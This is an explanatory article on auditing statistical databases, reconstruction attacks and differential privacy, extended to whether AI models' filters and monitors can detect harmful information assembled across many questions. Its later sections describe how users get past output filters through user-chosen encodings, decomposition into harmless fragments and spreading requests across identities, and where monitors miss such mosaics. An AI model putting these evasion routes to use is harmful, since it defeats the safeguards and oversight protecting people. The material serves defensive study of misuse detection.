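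Integer programming software combines linear programming with branching. Linear programming with rounding missed the disclosure of v in the earlier history built from the clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q". Branching software can detect it by setting v = 0 and trying p = 0 and p = 1 separately. With p = 0, the first two clauses require q = 1 and q̄ = 1, which contradicts q + q̄ = 1. With p = 1, the last two clauses lead to the same contradiction. Neither branch has a solution, even in fractions, so v must be 1. Two branches are enough for this history, which has 8,192 possible datasets, but in the worst case the number of branches doubles with each additional record that the software has to split.

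In a 2018 article in ACM Queue, Simson Garfinkel, John Abowd and Christian Martindale used a solver to reconstruct an invented census block of seven people from a table of statistics on age, sex, race and marital status. The table withheld every figure that concerned only one or two people. One entry listed three males with a median age of 30 and a mean age of 44, so the middle one is 30 and the other two ages add up to 102. That leaves 30 possible combinations of ages out of more than 300,000.

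Encoding the whole table as yes-or-no conditions produced 6,755 variables and 252,575 clauses. One free solver found a solution in about two seconds on a 2013 laptop, and another took less than 0.1 seconds. There was only one solution, so the table disclosed all seven records. Withholding two more statistics raised the number of solutions to eight, but the records of four of the seven people were the same in all eight.

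Garfinkel and colleagues thought these tools were probably not powerful enough to reconstruct a whole national census at once. But an attacker can work block by block, and for 70% of the blocks in the 2010 US census, 34 published tables determine every person's record. In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case, in which many datasets usually fit the statistics. As the real data, they used 50 blocks with 486 households from a synthetic file that the Census Bureau had released. Each household had ten attributes, such as its size and the age of the householder, and each block had 621 statistics.

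For each block, the program generated up to 100 consistent datasets and kept only the statements that were true in all of them. For each remaining statement, it searched for a consistent dataset that made the statement false. If no such dataset existed, the statistics disclosed the statement. Generating datasets first saves work because one counterexample eliminates a false statement, while confirming a true one requires ruling out every alternative.

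Only one of the 50 blocks had a single solution. Even so, for 166 of the 486 households, the statistics disclosed a combination of five attributes that no other household in the block shared. For 61 households they disclosed such a combination of eight attributes, and for two households all ten. The blocks averaged about ten households, and Liu and colleagues warn that larger datasets may require far more computation.

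Solvers can help even with undecidable problems if the owner accepts that they will sometimes stop without an answer. *Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that checks the database queries of web applications. The owner lists the information each user may see, and Blockaid allows a query only if its answer follows from that information, given the answers already returned for the same web page. For example, a calendar's users may see the details of events they attend. Blockaid blocks a query for the title of event 5 unless an earlier query for that page has shown that the user attends the event.

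Deciding whether a query is acceptable, given the owner's rules and earlier answers, is at least as hard as query determinacy, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Blockaid runs several solvers at once and blocks the query if none has proved it acceptable within five seconds. In tests on a social network, an online shop and a course management system, it blocked no legitimate query. Checking every query from scratch made one page take 39 seconds to load instead of about 0.16, so Blockaid stores each proof in a general form that also covers other users and other events. With the proofs stored, pages took 2% to 12% longer to load than without Blockaid. Its decisions depend only on the owner's rules, the query and earlier answers, so it is a simulatable auditor.

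### Worst cases and typical histories

The coNP-completeness proofs show that hard histories exist, but not that they are common. If a history has few answers, many datasets usually fit it, and a solver soon finds two that differ in the protected value. If it has very many answers, most of the solver's wrong guesses quickly lead to a contradiction. The hard histories tend to lie in between.

Simulations in *AuditLock* (2026), a paper on checking synthetic data before release, show that a hard problem can be easy in typical cases. The task was to recover 200, 400 or 800 hidden yes-or-no labels from precise averages. Linear programming that allowed labels to take fractional values recovered every label in at least 90% of runs once it had 0.55 averages per label, and in all runs at 0.6. A method that ignored the limits on the labels' values needed one average per label.

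The limits help because an entry whose true value is 0 can only rise, and one whose true value is 1 can only fall. Each independent answer removes one way of changing the entries without changing the answers. For random queries, once there are more answers than about half the number of entries, it is very unlikely that any remaining change moves every entry in a permitted direction.

A history that is easy for an auditor to check is also easy for an attacker to analyze, so this result helps auditors without making the data safer. A user can also deliberately construct a hard history. An auditor with a time limit must then either refuse to answer or release answers it has not checked.

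### How much noise prevents reconstruction?

The owner can also stop giving exact answers, for example by altering the data before anyone queries them. In *Using SAT-Solvers to Compute Inference-Proof Database Instances*, Tadros uses a solver to find a version of the database that fits what users already know but makes every potential secret false. Users can then query the altered copy, but some of its answers are wrong.

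More commonly, the owner adds random errors, or noise, to the answers. Small errors may not protect the exact values. In its 2021 census, Statistics Canada randomly rounded each count up or down to a multiple of 5, so every published count was within 4 of the truth. But it published exact total populations, and it rounded each count separately. West, Vecna and Chowdhury (2023), in *Random (Un)rounding*, give the example of a town of 48 people whose three age groups each have a published count of 20. Each group must have at least 16 people, and 3 × 16 = 48, so each has exactly 16. The chance that three counts of 16 all round up to 20 is less than 1%, but a census covers many places and categories, and West and colleagues recovered 624 exact values.

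In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how much error an owner needs to prevent reconstruction. Their database holds n yes-or-no values, each query asks for the number of yeses in a group, and every answer is within E of the truth. The theorem has two parts:

- A user with unlimited time who asks about every group can reconstruct nearly the whole database unless E is proportional to n.
- A user with polynomial time can reconstruct nearly the whole database from slightly more than n random queries unless E is at least about √n.

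The first part has a short proof. The user picks any dataset whose counts are all within E of the answers. Consider the group of people whose value is 1 in the real data and 0 in the chosen dataset. The two datasets' counts for this group differ by its whole size, but both are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same holds for the people whose value is 0 in the real data and 1 in the chosen dataset. The user is therefore wrong about at most 4E people.

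Random queries can rule out nearly every dataset that differs much from the true one if the errors in the answers are small. Suppose there are 10,000 people and errors of at most 5, and consider a candidate dataset that is wrong about 1,000 people, half in each direction. A random group contains about half of those 1,000, and their errors mostly cancel, but the candidate's count still typically misses the true one by about 16. A difference of more than 10 rules out the candidate, because both counts must be within 5 of the answer. This happens for about half of all random groups. There are about 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ ways to be wrong about exactly 1,000 people, and each query eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, so roughly 6,000 queries eliminate nearly every candidate that is wrong about 1,000 people or more. With errors of up to 100, which is √10,000, a query would rule out the candidate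 only if the counts differed by more than 200, which almost never happens.

Instead of searching through the candidates, the user can use linear programming to find values between 0 and 1 that fit every answer to within E, then round them to 0 or 1. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes this method, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reports that it succeeded against Diffix, a family of commercial systems that tried to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory requires. The simulations in *AuditLock* also fit the theorem. Rounding averages to steps of 0.1/√n did not stop the reconstruction, but steps of 1/√n nearly always did. A step of 1/√n in an average over n people corresponds to a step of √n in the total.

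An owner who limits the number of queries can add less noise to each answer. Dwork and Nissim (2004), in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, prove that for a database of n people, noise of about √T, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with n, is enough to protect the data over T queries if T is much smaller than n. For a million people and 10,000 queries, √T is 100. If those people are a random sample of a larger population, the sampling error in a typical count is several hundred, so the noise adds little to the uncertainty.

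### Differential privacy

In 2006, Dwork and Nissim, together with Frank McSherry and Adam Smith, introduced differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Near and He (2021), in *Differential Privacy for Databases*, give the standard definition. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data and every set S of possible outputs,

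P(M(D₁) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D₂) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less an output can reveal about one person. A looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

For numerical answers, the usual method is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, whose probability density at distance t from zero is proportional to e^(−t/b), where b is the scale of the noise. One person's record can change a count by at most 1, so changing a record moves the centre of the distribution by at most 1 and changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). Choosing b = 1/ε therefore gives ε-differential privacy. For other queries, b is the query's sensitivity divided by ε, where sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the answer.

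Under the composition rule, methods with guarantees ε₁, …, ε_k together satisfy (ε₁ + … + ε_k)-differential privacy. If the noise is independent, the probability of a whole list of answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Changing one person's data changes the i-th probability by a factor of at most e^εᵢ, and multiplying these factors adds the exponents. The owner can therefore set a total, called a privacy budget, and subtract each answer's ε from it.

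Suppose a hospital sets a privacy budget of 1 and allows twenty counting queries that use 0.05 each. Every answer gets Laplace noise of scale 1/0.05 = 20, which has a standard deviation of about 28 and keeps 95% of answers within 60 of the truth. The auditor only checks whether a new query would bring the total above 1, so it refuses every query after the twentieth. Anyone can predict this refusal from the number of queries, which means it discloses nothing about the data.

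Under this budget, all twenty answers together can multiply or divide a user's odds that a patient is ill by at most e, or about 2.7. Suppose a user thinks Ann has a 10% chance of being ill and already knows every other patient's diagnosis. Those odds are 1 to 9, so after the answers the user's probability stays between about 4% and 23%. This holds even if the user asks for one count with Ann and one without her, or asks the same question twenty times. Averaging twenty answers to the same question reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 6.3, but using the whole budget on a single answer would reduce it to 1.4.

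When a database adds Laplace noise to its answers, an auditor no longer has to check whether the protected value is the same in every consistent dataset. The noise has no maximum size, so every possible dataset could have produced any given list of answers, and no history can fully disclose a value. The way the database adds noise also limits partial disclosure. This limit holds for any sequence of queries, whatever the user already knows, and no later calculation on the answers can weaken it. The same limit applies to users who pool their answers, if they all draw on the same privacy budget.

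The guarantee covers only what a person's own data contribute to the output. In Near and He's example, a study finds that everybody over 50 enjoys tennis, so a reader can conclude that a particular 52-year-old does too, whether or not that person took part. The protection also weakens for groups. With ε = 1, the data of a family of four can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55.

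Statistics about many people can stay accurate despite this noise, since an error of 28 in a count of 10,000 is 0.3%. But the answer to a lookup such as "Is Ann ill?" is a count of 0 or 1, which noise of the same size hides. Another method, randomised response, gives the true answer to such a question with a fixed probability and the opposite answer otherwise. With ε = 0.05, the answer would be true only 51% of the time, or 73% if the hospital used its whole privacy budget on this question. A more accurate method would break the guarantee, which limits how much the output may depend on Ann's record. A doctor who needs Ann's diagnosis needs an exact answer, so the hospital has to control who can see it, as Blockaid does.

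### Does the hardness return?

Computational hardness still limits how many accurate answers an owner can give. Ullman's 2013 thesis, *Privacy and the Complexity of Simple Queries*, notes that adding independent noise to each answer lets the owner of a database with n records answer nearly n² counting queries with an error that is small compared with n. Methods that correlate the noise can answer exponentially many, but they take too long to run. Ullman proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient differentially private algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² arbitrary counting queries. An owner who reaches this limit has to give fewer or less accurate answers, but the privacy guarantee still holds.

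A stronger objection is that someone has to check that the program adding the noise is differentially private. This is undecidable in general, and *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019) proves that it is coNP^#P-complete even for programs that make random choices but have no loops. In a coNP^#P problem, a "no" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time with the help of a solver that counts the solutions of NP problems. Here the proof is two databases that differ in one person's data, and an output that is more than e^ε times as likely for one as for the other. The solver finds the two probabilities by counting the sequences of coin flips that lead to that output. The class contains coNP, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ, so checking a noisy program is, as far as anyone knows, harder than auditing exact counts of yes-or-no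 data.

The hardness proof starts from a formula φ with two sets of variables, x and y. Deciding whether, for every x, at most half of the choices of y make φ true is a complete problem for this class. Gaboardi and colleagues build a program that takes one secret bit, picks x and y at random and flips a coin. If the coin shows tails and φ is false, the program reverses the bit, and in every case it outputs x and the resulting bit. For any x where at most half of the choices of y make φ true, the program reverses the bit with a probability between ¼ and ½, so each output containing that x is at most three times as likely for one value of the secret as for the other. For any other x, that probability is below ¼ and the ratio exceeds 3. The program is therefore private with ε = ln 3 exactly when at most half of the choices of y make φ true for every x. Even approximating a program's ε is NP-hard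 and coNP-hard.

Checking privacy is hard when the program is arbitrary. A database owner can avoid that problem by building the system from parts already proved private, such as counts with Laplace noise, and adding up their privacy losses. The proof for a noisy count is a few lines long and covers every database and every group of people, so nobody has to repeat it for each new query. This method excludes some programs that are private but cannot be proved so from their parts, much as a cautious auditor refuses some harmless queries.

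The sum of the individual privacy losses may also overstate the real total. Finding the smallest valid bound on the total is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. But the sum is always a valid bound, and a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest one as closely as the owner likes.

Proofs and code can still contain mistakes. Gaboardi and colleagues note that researchers have published several incorrect versions of one well-known algorithm, and that computers cannot sample exactly from the continuous distributions that the proofs assume. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a way to test an implementation. The tester runs it many times, randomly including or omitting one particular record each time, and a program guesses from the output whether the record was included. If the software is supposed to guarantee ε = 1, the guesses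 can be right at most 73% of the time, so a success rate of 90% over thousands of runs would reveal a bug. A low success rate does not rule out a bug, because a better guessing program might succeed more often.

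## Do the hardness results carry over to questions asked of an AI model?

All the hardness results carry over unchanged if a language model only passes questions on to a database. If it answers from general knowledge acquired in training, none of them applies as a theorem. The danger then is harmful assembly, in which a user combines individually harmless answers into something dangerous. Researchers have begun to prove separate theorems about harmful assembly.

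### A model in front of a database

Some databases accept questions in plain words. A language model turns each question into SQL, the database runs it, and the user gets the result. *SAFENLIDB* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a student database whose users must not see names together with learning disabilities. Even if each answer obeys this rule, a user who compares several answers can learn which student has a disability.

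The hard histories from the coNP-completeness proof for yes-or-no data can also be written as ordinary questions. Each query counts the yeses among at most seven records, so a user can ask "How many of these seven patients are ill?" and list seven names. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses becomes 250 such questions about 701 patients. If a checker could judge every conversation of this kind correctly in polynomial time, P would equal NP. This applies to language models as well as conventional programs, because a model that reads a conversation and writes a verdict in polynomial time is itself a polynomial-time algorithm. If the model chooses its words at random, the argument needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. No algorithm can judge every history correctly if users' questions can become any SQL query.

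The remedies carry over too. An auditor can check the SQL that the database is about to run instead of the user's question. The language model may still misunderstand a question and fetch the wrong statistic, but the auditor will have checked the query behind every statistic the user receives.

Liu and colleagues instead train the language model to judge whether a question is safe. The model's inputs are the table and column names, the owner's rules in plain language, the earlier questions with their SQL, and the new question. It does not use the query results, so its refusals reveal nothing about the data. But a model with only these inputs cannot detect a count that is dangerous because of its result, such as seven ill patients out of seven. In tests, the trained model judged conversations more accurately than larger models without this training. This doesn't conflict with the hardness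 results, since the test conversations need not include any hard histories.

### When there is no table

A model that answers from general knowledge has no fixed table behind it, so there is no list of consistent datasets and no exact meaning for "the value is the same in all of them". Nearly every premise of database auditing changes:

| | Database audit | Model answering from general knowledge |
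|---|---|---|
| What is protected | An entry in a table, such as Dodd's salary | Knowledge or an ability, such as how to write a damaging program |
| Who defines harm | The owner names the entries, and disclosure has a mathematical definition | The provider writes a policy in words, which people or programs interpret |
| What the user already knows | Conditions that the auditor can add, if it knows them | Anything from books, websites, work or other models |
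| The answers | True and exact, or a refusal | Sometimes wrong, often vague, and different from one attempt to the next |
| The user's intent | Irrelevant | Often decides whether an answer does harm |

For a database, there is a short proof when a history of answered queries is safe. When the concern is that a user could assemble something dangerous from an AI model's answers, the dangerous product itself proves that the answers were sufficient, as long as someone can quickly check that it works. Proving that the answers can't be used to make anything dangerous may require ruling out every way of combining them. Compared with the database case, an auditor can therefore justify an alarm more easily but has more difficulty clearing an innocent user.

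Detection is harder without a definition of harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats the set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance, so nobody can give a monitor the complete list. A database auditor can be slow to decide whether a history of answers discloses a protected value, but that question always has a right answer, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether a series of chemistry answers reveals too much.

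The user's outside knowledge also makes detection harder, because the auditor cannot tell how much the answers add to it. Someone who already knows most of a procedure may need only one answer, while a novice may be unable to use fifty. Outside knowledge includes answers that other users pass on. A database auditor can guard against such collusion by keeping one history for all users, but with millions of users, a model's shared history would soon contain nearly every harmless piece of a procedure. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that the same visible record of requests could come from one person collecting all the answers or from many people who never share them.

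An AI model's replies may be wrong, so a user can't deduce anything from them with certainty, and disclosure is always partial. That limits the harm, but an auditor has to judge whether each reply is correct, whereas a database auditor can treat every answer as true. Adding noise is no substitute for this judgement, because differential privacy still reveals general facts, and most dangerous technical knowledge consists of general facts.

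Detection is also harder with an AI model because the harm can depend on the user's intent. A total that exposes Dodd's salary does so whatever the user's reason for asking. But an explanation of how a common poison affects the body helps a nurse and could help a murderer, and the two may ask identical questions. If their histories are also identical, a monitor has to judge them the same way, however much computing power it has. People sometimes reveal their purpose, and a monitor can use such clues, which are irrelevant to a database audit.

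The proof that auditing counts is coNP-complete therefore applies to detecting harmful assembly only by analogy. Completeness is a property of a precisely defined problem, and the proofs for databases depend on exact answers about a fixed set of records. Still, as with a database, checking an AI model's answers one at a time can miss what they reveal together.

### What can a filter decide about an output?

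Model providers often filter a model's output, passing permitted text and replacing anything else, for example with a refusal. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies the limits of filters that judge what a text means.

Their argument for undecidability concerns programs, which language models can write. By Rice's theorem of 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. As with database queries, this is because no algorithm can tell which programs stop. For example, a program that runs a harmless program P and then deletes the user's files is dangerous exactly when P stops.

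Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply in practice, because real computers have limited memory and models read and write texts of limited length. They point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard. Like a cautious database auditor, a filter could block every program it cannot prove harmless, but it would then block many useful programs.

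Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that holds for texts of limited length. An encrypted text is as harmful as the original to a reader who has the key. Suppose a user can tell the model to apply any reversible code to its output, and the filter doesn't know which code the user chose. Any permitted text might then be the coded form of a forbidden one, so a filter that has to block all coded forms must block everything. The only other consistent rule is to block nothing. The argument assumes that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues note that it does not strictly apply to a filter that also considers the user's request, which would contain the instruction to use a code.

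They also argue that a user can assemble a forbidden text from permitted pieces, whatever rule the filter applies. Any complex text consists of simpler parts and a structure that joins them. If the text is broken down far enough, to single letters if necessary, the filter has to permit the parts or the model would be useless. A filter that examines each output separately can ensure that each one is permitted, but it can't check the structure, which may exist only in the user's head.

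This argument shows that such a filter can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that a given set of answers is dangerous. Someone who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters must already know the text, and so learns nothing from the model. Glukhov and colleagues therefore conclude that the risk must be assessed case by case. The answers matter most when the parts are hard to obtain and the structure is easy to guess.

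A provider could remove the uncertainty by limiting users to a fixed list of approved questions and answers and checking every combination in advance. This resembles limiting a database to range queries. Glukhov and colleagues consider it possible in principle, but it would probably take too many resources, and the model would become little more than a lookup table.

### A measure of leakage over many answers

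Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replace the question of whether each output is permitted with the question of how much a user learns from all of them. They assume a list of forbidden questions, and for each one a set A of answers that a user should not come to believe. The user starts with some belief p(a) in each possible answer a, and ends with the belief p(a | h) after a history h. The leakage is the sum, over the answers a in A, of

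p(a | h) · ln( p(a | h) / p(a) ).

For example, suppose a forbidden question has four possible answers, one of them in A, and the user starts with a 25% belief in each. If the model's replies to other questions raise the belief in the answer in A to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 3.6, or about 1.15. Multiplying by the final belief gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% both multiply the belief by nine, but the leakage is 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Unlike the usual measure of information, the sum ignores growing confidence in answers outside A, because a provider doesn't mind if a would-be attacker becomes convinced of something harmless.

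A safeguard meets the standard for k questions with limit ε if the leakage, averaged over the randomness in the replies, is at most ε for every choice of k questions and every starting belief in a given collection. This is a form of partial disclosure, and like the probabilistic definition used for databases, it depends on how well the assumed beliefs match those of real users.

Checking every set of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues also bound the total leakage using the leakage of single answers. If each answer alone leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. This extra term is zero if, for example, each answer depends only on the answer to the forbidden question, but it is large in the cases that matter most for assembly. In the college example, neither total alone reveals much about Dodd's salary, but for any given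 value of that salary, each total determines the other. Adding up the separate leaks misses this dependence, which accounts for nearly all of the disclosure.

One proposed safeguard limits the leakage from each answer by giving the model's real reply with probability t and a safe reply, such as an empty one, otherwise. Leakage is proportional to t, so t is set to the permitted leakage divided by the most that any single reply could leak. Suppose a reply could at worst take a user from 25% confidence to certainty, which is a leakage of ln 4, or about 1.39, and the provider allows 0.139. Then t is 0.1, and the model gives its real reply one time in ten, even to honest users. Because the limit applies to the average leakage, a dangerous reply still gets through in full one time in ten.

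Other safeguards can be more selective, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all of them. They measure a reply's usefulness by how much it tells honest users about their own question. That usefulness is at most ε plus two quantities. One is the uncertainty about the honest question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the nearest forbidden question. The other is how far the reply moves an attacker towards permitted answers. The trade-off between safety and usefulness is therefore severe where honest and forbidden questions have nearly the same answers, as they may for a virologist. The theorem implies no such loss for someone who asks about French grammar. Because the limit concerns information, it would hold even with unlimited computing power.

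### A game between a user and a defender

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of N turns to study how much a safeguard has to remember, which neither of the analyses above covers. In each turn, a user sends a prompt, and a defender, which stands for the model and its safeguards, replies or refuses. The user's purpose is either malicious or benign, and the defender does not know which. A mosaic is a conversation in which every exchange is harmless by itself but the whole is harmful.

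A defender is fully safe if no malicious user can bring about a harmful conversation, whatever their purpose or strategy. Helpfulness to benign users is scored separately because refusing every prompt would be an optimal strategy in a game that rewarded only safety. Users who coordinate count as one user if the defender sees all their prompts together.

An ambiguous fragment is a prompt that is harmless by itself but can be the last message in two different conversations, one where a benign user needs an answer and one where any answer completes a mosaic for a malicious user. For example, "When does the museum close?" might come from someone planning a family visit, or from someone who said at the start that they want to hide in the building overnight and steal a painting.

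La Malfa and colleagues prove that if an ambiguous fragment exists, a defender that receives only the current prompt can't be fully safe and also help the benign user. Let p be the probability that the defender answers the fragment. The prompt is the same in the benign and malicious conversations, so p is the same too. The malicious user succeeds with probability at least p, so full safety requires p = 0, and then the benign user never gets an answer.

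Showing the defender a fixed number of recent prompts does not solve the problem. For a defender that sees the last h prompts of a conversation with more than h turns, La Malfa and colleagues construct two conversations that differ only in their opening prompts. At the last turn, the opening prompt is out of view, so the defender sees the same thing in both conversations and the previous proof applies again. The proof requires the window to exclude the defender's own replies, because the defender could otherwise use the wording of each reply to carry information forward indefinitely.

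In this construction, a conversation is harmful exactly when it opens with one particular prompt and the defender answers the last prompt. The theorem therefore shows that some harmful conversations can't be detected by checking any fixed window shorter than the conversation, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### The tracker and what it costs

The defender can avoid this limit with a tracker, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman. A tracker is a state that changes with each exchange and depends only on the previous state, the last reply and the new prompt. It summarises the conversation, much as Audit Expert's matrix summarises a history of totals.

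A history is unsafe to answer if a reply now could lead to a harmful conversation even if the defender refuses everything afterwards. An exact tracker never has the same state for a safe history and an unsafe one, so the defender can reply in safe states and refuse in the others. This defender is fully safe because its last reply in any conversation was made in a safe state and only refusals followed, so by definition the conversation is not harmful.

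Proving that the defender is also helpful requires further assumptions. Refusals alone must never cause harm, and a single reply must be able to help every benign user who reaches the same state with the same prompt. The most demanding assumption is that whenever a benign user needs an answer, answering is safe given the history. This excludes cases in which a nurse and a murderer have identical conversations. In those cases, the argument about the probability p applies to every defender, including one that remembers everything.

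An exact tracker may need exponentially many states. Suppose that a reply is harmful once m particular prompts have all appeared. La Malfa and colleagues show that the tracker needs a different state for each subset of these prompts, and so at least 2ᵐ states. If two different subsets shared a state, one of them, S, would contain a prompt that the other, R, lacks. Suppose both conversations then continue with exactly the prompts that S lacks. The conversation that began with S now contains all m prompts, and the other still lacks at least one. But the tracker started from the same state and received the same prompts in both, so it gives the same verdict on both, and one verdict is wrong.

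This bound is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a tracker needs only one bit per prompt to record which of the m prompts have appeared. With 100 prompts there are about 10³⁰ possible states, but the current one fits in 13 bytes.

A second exponential bound concerns recognising harm. Suppose the defender has stored N items from the conversation and can ask a black box whether any given subset of them, together with the new prompt, makes something harmful. If the black box's answers follow no pattern, the only harmful subset might be the last one the defender tries, so the defender needs 2ᴺ questions in the worst case. A randomised method that may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least a third as many on average, which is more than 350 million questions for 30 items.

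If harm is monotone, meaning that adding items to a harmful set never makes it harmless, the defender needs to ask only one question, about the whole set. Harm from combining answers is probably monotone in most real cases, because a user can ignore answers that don't help. Full disclosure in databases is monotone too, since further answers can only rule out more datasets, and the hard part there is the single check of the whole history. For a language model, the hard part is the black box's task of judging correctly whether a long and varied collection of answers is dangerous.

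### Learning a tracker from examples

La Malfa and colleagues stress that the number of states does not determine how hard a tracker is to learn. Suppose a conversation becomes unsafe once it has included every prompt in some unknown subset of n known prompts. A program can learn the subset from conversations labelled safe or unsafe, by keeping only the prompts that occur in every unsafe one. With n = 100, about 7,400 random examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1%, with 99% probability. The program never labels a safe conversation unsafe, so its only errors are unsafe conversations that it misses.

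A low average error rate is a much weaker guarantee than full safety. If unsafe conversations make up 1% of the examples, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time, but every attack succeeds. An attacker can look for the rare conversations that a monitor misjudges.

Certifying that a monitor catches the unknown combination can require far more data. Suppose the combination is five prompts out of 100, and each labelled example contains at most ten of the 100. There are about 75 million possible combinations, and one example can test at most 252 of them. By their theorem, a program needs nearly 300,000 examples to identify the combination with 99% probability. With only 10,000 examples, a program that must still catch the combination with 99% probability has to refuse, on average, at least 92% of the harmless combinations of five prompts.

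These figures assume that the program learns only from the labels and doesn't use the meaning of the prompts. A monitor with knowledge of chemistry wouldn't start by treating all 75 million combinations as equally plausible. But the guarantee would then depend on how accurate that knowledge is, which the theorem doesn't measure.

Misses and false alarms also accumulate differently. If a monitor misses an unsafe history with probability at most 1% at each turn, the upper bound on the probability of harm over 50 turns is 50%. If helpfulness adds up turn by turn, a 1% false alarm rate reduces the total helpfulness to benign users by at most about 1%, however long the conversation is. A monitor for long conversations therefore needs a very low miss rate, even if that means more false alarms.

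### Does hardness make detection hopeless?

Even for databases, the hardness of auditing doesn't make detection hopeless, because solvers and cautious auditors handle many query histories even though no fast algorithm could handle them all. The hardness results are weaker evidence still about general knowledge, because they were proved for a different problem.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a hardness theorem about filters for language models. Under the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, it shows that for some models no filter much faster than the model itself can recognise every harmful prompt. A time-lock puzzle is one that nobody can solve faster than a set time. The theorem doesn't rule out a monitor that uses as much computation as the model, and it concerns single prompts, not what someone can assemble from many answers.

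Checking a whole history for pieces that combine into something harmful can be fast if the rules for combining them are written down. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes systems of abilities with rules of the form "these abilities together give that one". In a travel example, a customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search together allow a program to find the best price. To find everything that a set of abilities leads to, an algorithm counts the missing requirements for each rule. It lowers the count whenever a requirement turns up, and adds the rule's result to the set when the count reaches zero. For n abilities and m rules with at most k requirements each, this takes time proportional to n + mk. With 10,000 abilities and 100,000 rules of up to five requirements, that is about half a million steps.

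Two sets of abilities can each be safe but dangerous when combined if a rule has two requirements, so an auditor has to run the algorithm on the combined set, but only once. An auditor can also quickly decide whether a set is a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any member, by running the same algorithm on the whole set and then once without each member in turn. These runs are enough because additional abilities never remove others. Spera states that this problem is coNP-complete, which can therefore be true only if P = NP.

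Detection isn't necessarily feasible just because the hardness theorems don't apply. The fast algorithm needs a complete list of rules, and nobody has one for chemistry or computer security. The tracker needs a way to tell which histories are unsafe to answer. Asking the black box a single question works only if the black box is always right. In Audit Expert, each query specifies which records it covers, and the rules for combining totals are ordinary arithmetic. A conversation in plain language provides neither, so a monitor has to estimate both and may often be wrong, even though the calculation is short.

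Some of the obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. If P = NP, an auditor could check any history of counts of yes-or-no values in polynomial time. But it still could not tell which of two users means harm if their conversations are identical, or whether two strangers will share their answers if it sees only their requests.

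## How well can harmful assembly across many questions be detected in practice?

Companies that offer language models monitor their use with separate programs, often themselves language models, that read what users ask and what the main model replies. These monitors give each request, conversation or user a suspicion score, for example from 1 to 10, and raise an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. The score is a judgement of risk and does not establish whether a history of answers discloses something, whereas Audit Expert can prove its verdicts about totals. The operator chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more misuse but raises more false alarms.

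Monitoring takes three main forms, each with a counterpart in database protection:

| Form | Database counterpart | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Review after the fact | Offline auditing | Programs and staff search past conversations for misuse, after the answers have gone out |
| Running judgement | Online auditing | A program scores each new request in the light of earlier ones and can stop the answer |
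| Cumulative limit | Privacy budget | A counter adds up what a user has received and stops further answers at a fixed total |

An operator can combine automated systems with human review. Anthropic, for example, uses both, and it can disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

### Reviewing past use

Anthropic's *Clio* system, described in *Clio* (2024), groups conversations by topic, and the company used it to find coordinated misuse that no single conversation revealed. In February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described a method for examining one user at a time. It was for a version of Claude that operates a computer. A request to click a button, for instance, might come from someone testing a website or from someone defrauding advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. The method has three steps:

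1. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred words or fewer, including what the user seemed to want and any real-world effects.
2. A model reads hundreds of one user's summaries together, writes a report on the overall pattern, assigns it a level of harm and cites typical interactions.
3. If the report looks suspicious, a member of staff reads the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

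Staff compared the summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. The method also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its written list of harms did not cover. But reviewers opened a user's interactions only if the report looked suspicious, so this procedure cannot measure how much misuse the reports miss.

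Published accounts of disrupted operations have the same gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse, but it covers only misuse that the company found. Review after the fact can also come too late, since one intruder in these cases went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

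### Reading requests together

Several studies in 2025 and 2026 compared monitors that judge requests or conversations one at a time with monitors that judge them together. The main measures are the detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

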